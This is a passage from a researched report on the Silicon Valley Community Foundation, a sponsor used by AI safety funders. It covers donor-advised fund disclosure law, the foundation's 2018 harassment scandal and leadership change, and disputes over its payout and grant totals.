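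These reasons are weaker for the largest AI safety funders, whose identities are already public. Open Philanthropy and SFF publish grants that the law would let them keep private, and every match above depends on those published records. But funders choose which grants to include and can stop publishing at any time. The records also can't identify donors who publish nothing, one of whom may have funded the $10 million to Constellation.

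### Disclosure law in 2026

As of 2026, federal law lets a sponsor leave the account and the adviser off its public return, and the tax act of July 2025 did not change that. The best-known federal bill on donor-advised funds, the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act of 2021, lapsed when the 117th Congress ended in January 2023. It mainly concerned how quickly accounts pay out and would not have required sponsors to publish the name behind each grant.

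A 2019 California bill by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, AB 1712, would have required sponsors to report on individual accounts to the state, but it did not pass. In 2021, the state lost a related Supreme Court case, *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, over its demand that charities give the attorney general their full Schedule B, which lists major donors' names. California had promised to keep the names confidential, but the plaintiffs found nearly 2,000 of the schedules on the attorney general's website. The majority held that the state's interest in policing fraud did not justify collecting donor names from every charity, particularly as investigators rarely used them.

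The ruling makes a new state demand for donors' names risky, though it leaves federal reporting on Schedule B in place. A rule that identified each account by number instead of name would probably be easier to defend. It would protect the engineer in the example above, at least until someone connected her to the number, and would still show whether SVCF's $5.2 million to BERI in 2022 came from one account or several.

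## What investigators and reporters found about the foundation

In 2018, SVCF's chief fundraiser and then its chief executive, Emmett Carson, left after former staff publicly accused the foundation of bullying and harassment. Critics also accused it of accumulating charitable money while giving less to its own region. Both issues matter to AI safety funders because they rely on SVCF to look after their money and pay their grants.

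### From the first report to Carson's exit

A former employee emailed the reporter Marc Gunther in September 2017 about harassment by Carson's second in command. Gunther writes in *Transparency, accountability and a troubled workplace at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation* that he put the source off because the allegations were a decade old. In January the source sent him a link to Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers anonymously. SVCF's reviews were so bad that he began calling former employees.

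The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Star Performer Created a 'Toxic Culture'* (2018), published on April 18, drew on interviews with 19 former employees, most of them anonymous, about working for the chief fundraiser, Mari Ellen Loijens. They described screaming, public humiliation and frequent sexual comments. One woman said that Loijens had propositioned her at a party years earlier, and that human resources promised to protect her but left her reporting to Loijens. A former vice president said Carson changed the subject whenever she raised Loijens's behavior. One of the 19 disagreed with the rest and called Loijens one of the best bosses they had ever had. Loijens did not respond to the newspaper's questions, and she resigned the day after the article appeared.

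Carson had told the news site Inside Philanthropy on April 12 that there had been "no formal reports of inappropriate conduct involving any employee". A week later, in a Twitter exchange with a former employee, he acknowledged two complaints to human resources, one of them about himself. He had also cited a staff survey in which 94 percent felt safe at work. SVCF staff (2018) disputed that figure in an April 25 letter to the board initialed by 65 people, roughly half the workforce. They wrote that the question was about physical safety, such as fire sprinklers and emergency exits. In the same survey, only 33 percent felt they could give honest opinions without fear of the consequences.

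The letter asked the board to put Carson and the head of human resources, Daiva Natochy, on leave, and to investigate both of them and the chief operating officer, Paul Velaski. Another 25 people, all former employees, put their names to a second letter calling for Carson's dismissal. The board had already widened its inquiry that week and hired a second law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner. On April 26 it put Carson on paid leave and made Greg Avis, a founding board member, interim chief executive, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Silicon Valley Fund's CEO Placed on Leave* (2018). Natochy's resignation became public on May 1, and Carson left on June 27.

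### What the inquiry substantiated

Boies Schiller Flexner's lawyers conducted 82 interviews, mostly with current and former employees, and read the first law firm's notes on 45 more. SVCF published a 13-page summary. According to the extracts in *Emmett Carson* (Gunther, 2018), the lawyers substantiated "multiple allegations" from the press. They also found credible evidence of racial and sexual comments and bullying by former executives that no news outlet had reported.

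The lawyers found that fear of retaliation and distrust of human resources were widespread across SVCF. Sexual, racial and crude remarks were less common but had become "normalized" in certain divisions. The complaints system often failed, and many employees thought some executives were "untouchable", according to a further extract published by KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster.

These extracts confirm a pattern of abuse, but they do not address each of the newspaper's allegations and so do not establish every incident, such as the one at the party. They refer to executives by position instead of name. The lawyers concluded that the "command-and-control" style of the former chief executive and a former senior development executive had contributed to the fear. This finding concerns how Carson managed and does not establish exactly what he knew about Loijens.

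The lawyers concluded that the board had not known about the specific misconduct. Executives had given directors incomplete and sometimes misleading answers about the workplace. Gunther thought the directors should still have pressed harder, since anyone could read the Glassdoor reviews. The board accepted that the failure "happened under our watch". It also said the investigation had found no financial impropriety, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Emmett Carson Steps Down as Silicon Valley Fund Admits Missteps* (2018).

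Carson never accepted the central accusation that he had tolerated abuse for years. In April he told donors that the sexual harassment claims "were new to us", which former employees disputed. In his parting statement he wrote that some staff had felt unheard or had not trusted the complaints system, and that he regretted "any role that I may have played" in those feelings. He spent much of the statement defending SVCF's growth and its support for giving outside the region. The following year he became chief operating officer of the Lucas Museum of Narrative Art in Los Angeles.

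### The cost

The board did not disclose the terms of Carson's departure, but SVCF's tax returns list his pay. In ProPublica's data, the 2018 return lists $703,768 for Carson, who left halfway through the year, compared with $805,000 for all of 2017. The 2019 return lists another $477,253 for him as former chief executive. Together, the two payments exceed half a year's pay at his 2017 rate by about $780,000. Most of the excess is probably severance, although some could be deferred pay or unused leave.

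The law firms' fees were an additional cost. Avis told donors in a letter that SVCF would pay for the inquiry from its operating surplus and, if necessary, its reserves, not from donor-advised funds. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *More Turmoil at Silicon Valley Community Foundation as Chief HR Official Resigns* (2018), which reported the letter, gave no estimate of the cost.

Replacing Carson was expensive too. The 2018 tax return lists $557,500 for his successor, Nicole Taylor, who started that December. That presumably includes a signing bonus, since she worked only a few weeks that year.

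### Growth and the workplace

Several critics traced the abuse to SVCF's pursuit of assets. SVCF grew 17 percent a year in its first decade, compared with an average of 5 percent for community foundations, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Charity That Big Tech Built*. Growth also paid for staff, because community foundations collect fees on the assets they hold. A former employee told the Chronicle that Carson valued asset growth "above all other measures" and that Loijens got the credit for it. The Conversation's *Silicon Valley's cautionary tale* gives the amount credited to her as $8.3 billion.

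The inquiry supports much of this account. Employees told the lawyers about a "results at all costs" attitude, and the lawyers found that SVCF had overlooked unacceptable behavior by at least one executive who was getting good results. They found that in other cases SVCF had put growth ahead of the well-being of staff who worked long hours to keep up with it.

Staff turnover is weaker evidence. Between the start of 2016 and April 2018, 73 people left SVCF, which had a staff of about 140. SVCF replied that high turnover was typical among fundraisers and in Silicon Valley, and that its departing employees had stayed about as long as employees at Apple and Google. This could explain the overall rate, though three members of the fundraising team quit within days of each other in March 2018 without new jobs.

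*Growth or Mission*, an opinion article in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, goes further and blames SVCF's main business, sponsoring donor-advised funds, for amplifying its faults into a public meltdown. This is plausible because only $19.2 million of the $1.3 billion that SVCF granted in 2016 was its own money, according to Gunther (2017), in *The trouble with donor-advised funds*. A fundraiser who kept wealthy donors happy mattered far more to SVCF's size than anyone choosing local grants. But many other charities sponsor such funds and have had no comparable scandal, and the lawyers blamed the way executives ran the workplace. The evidence that SVCF protected a successful fundraiser is strong, but the case against donor-advised funds themselves is mostly inference.

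### The dispute over payout

A donor-advised fund has no legal minimum payout, so a sponsor's assets can grow for years while charities wait. In May 2018, The Atlantic published *The 'Black Hole' That Sucks Up Silicon Valley's Money* (Semuels, 2018), which accused SVCF of letting this happen. Semuels reported that SVCF's grants to the nine-county Bay Area had fallen by 46 percent in 2017 while its assets had risen by 64 percent. Al Cantor, a consultant to nonprofits, told her that local groups called the foundation the "Death Star". KQED repeated the 46 percent figure on a program with Semuels as a guest, so the broadcast does not independently confirm it.

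SVCF's total assets did rise from $8.2 billion to $13.5 billion, but the figure is misleading. In 2017 its net assets, excluding its supporting organizations, grew by $5.2 billion, while its income exceeded its spending by only $0.5 billion. Nearly all the growth therefore came from rising asset prices, and much of it was lost the next year when cryptocurrency crashed.

The 46 percent drop is harder to check. The Conversation reports that a third of SVCF's 2017 grants went to groups in the nine counties, which would be about $430 million. If that was 46 percent less than the year before, the 2016 figure was about $800 million, or more than 60 percent of all SVCF's grants that year. A swing that large suggests that one or two very large local grants may have inflated the 2016 figure, so the drop could be real without showing a general retreat from the region.

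"Local" is also a broad category. The nine Bay Area counties include Berkeley, so SVCF's $3.75 million grant to MIRI in 2017 would count as local, though it did not fund services such as food banks or housing charities in San José.

Responding to complaints about SVCF's local giving, Carson wrote in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's residents were born outside the region, so it was natural for their giving to reach beyond it. In her 2024 Chronicle of Philanthropy interview, Taylor called the worry about donor-advised funds "bizarre", because private foundations hold billions and need to give away only a fraction each year. She said SVCF's largest accounts were also its most active, paying out hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

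### Why the grant totals disagree

Taylor's best evidence is the growth in grants, from $1.3 billion in 2017 to nearly $4.6 billion in 2023. But SVCF's tax returns show higher totals than the figures reported in the press, sometimes by more than a billion dollars.

| Year | Grants as reported in the press | Tax return |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion in total expenses |
| 2018 | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion in total expenses |
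| 2022 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion in total expenses |
| 2023 | $4.6 billion | $5.1 billion in grants |
| 2024 | $1.5 billion | $3.3 billion in grants |

Running costs explain little of the gap. SVCF's non-grant expenses were about $75 million in 2023, based on the grant total on GrantWatch, a site that lists funding for nonprofits.

Timing probably explains some of the difference in 2023, because the return can include grants that SVCF had approved but not yet paid. SVCF's liabilities rose by $1.2 billion that year, which suggests it had promised far more than it had paid. But timing can't explain all of the difference. Subtracting all $1.2 billion would leave $3.9 billion, well below Taylor's figure, and liabilities hardly changed in 2022, when the gap was wider.

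The two sets of figures may also cover different organizations. SVCF's return excludes its supporting organizations, so money SVCF gives them counts as a grant. A combined total would leave out those internal transfers and add the grants the supporting organizations made to others. Without a published reconciliation, it is impossible to say how much each difference contributes.

The $1.59 billion transfer to National Philanthropic Trust is a more obvious possible explanation for the 2024 gap. *Nicole Taylor*, a TIME profile (Booth, 2025), puts SVCF's distributions that year at $1.5 billion. The return reports $3.3 billion, which includes the transfer. Without it, the total is about $1.7 billion, close to TIME's figure.

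That payment also shows how a single grant can distort a payout rate. SVCF paid out about 32 percent of the $10.4 billion in assets it held at the start of 2024. Without the transfer to the trust, the rate is between 16 and 17 percent. The trust also sponsors donor-advised funds, so the transferred money may still be in an account whose donor has not yet recommended a grant.

This is a problem for the proposal in Robert Foster's *The Case for Ranking Donor-Advised Funds* (*Stanford Social Innovation Review*, August 2026). Foster calls for a public ranking of sponsors by the share of their assets they deploy, so that they would compete to give money away instead of accumulating it. He notes that assets in American donor-advised funds reached $326 billion in 2024, up more than 27 percent in a year. If the ranking counted transfers between sponsors, SVCF would get credit for money that had only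 moved to another sponsor. Averaging over several years would reduce the effect of unusually large grants, but transfers would have to be excluded entirely.

Even a corrected ranking would reveal little about idle accounts. If Taylor is right that the largest accounts are the most active, a few donors could produce a high rate for SVCF while hundreds of others gave nothing. Her two-year rule for inactive accounts limits this, but an account can satisfy it with one small grant. The ranking also would not show how quickly AI safety donors spend their money, because it would measure the sponsor as a whole.

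### Changes under Nicole Taylor

The board named Taylor chief executive in November 2018. She had earlier led the East Bay Community Foundation and came to SVCF from Arizona State University's foundation. By then the board had promised changes to SVCF's policies, governance and reporting, including exit interviews and a ban on retaliation.

SVCF also hired the consultancy Bridgespan to help it write a strategic plan. The Hewlett Foundation gave $265,000 for the work, which ran from June 2019 to April 2020. The plan was meant to set goals for SVCF's impact and a strategy for working with donors. Taylor has since set up funds for donors who are unsure where to give, covering causes such as housing, immigration and local journalism. According to her biography on the Carnegie Foundation's website, she has renewed SVCF's focus on San Mateo and Santa Clara counties and worked to increase local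 giving by its donors.

The clearest result is the change of leadership, since none of the ten highly paid staff on SVCF's 2017 tax return appears on the 2021 list. The evidence on the workplace is weaker, because the board's promises and Taylor's biography describe intentions and efforts rather than results. A new staff survey would be a better test, particularly if it repeated the question on which SVCF scored 33 percent. The increase in total grants doesn't show whether local giving improved, since Taylor attributed the 2023 jump to a few large donors who "doubled down big" on causes they cared about. Early in the pandemic, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's profile *A Test of Leadership* judged the success of her turnaround "anything but assured". She was still chief executive in 2025, when TIME profiled her.

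### AI safety donors and the crisis

Loijens had a direct connection to the largest AI safety donors, Tuna and Moskovitz. The Chronicle reported in April 2018 that she sat on the boards of several grantmaking organizations housed at SVCF, including one the couple led. This was presumably the original Good Ventures, the supporting organization that closed at the end of that year. Only the timing suggests that the scandal hastened the closure, and the couple already had a private foundation and an SVCF account that could do the same work.

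AI safety funders kept using SVCF after the scandal. In about 2020, Open Philanthropy still described the account there as its usual route for grants. SFF, which began in 2019, opened its own account there when the scandal was already public.

Donors as a whole did not stop giving to the foundation either. Contributions rose from $1.5 billion in 2017 to $2.0 billion in 2018, fell to $1.2 billion in 2019, and recovered to $2.1 billion in 2020. The scandal may have contributed to the 2019 drop, but one very large gift could change a year's total by that much.

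The actress Rose McGowan decided against opening an account at SVCF after an employee pointed her to the Glassdoor reviews. Steve Kirsch, a technology entrepreneur with a multimillion-dollar account, told the Chronicle he was surprised only that Carson's suspension "didn't happen sooner". The newspaper's reports from April to June 2018 name Moskovitz and Tuna among SVCF's major donors but don't quote them or any other AI safety funder. They may have raised the matter privately with the board or commented elsewhere.
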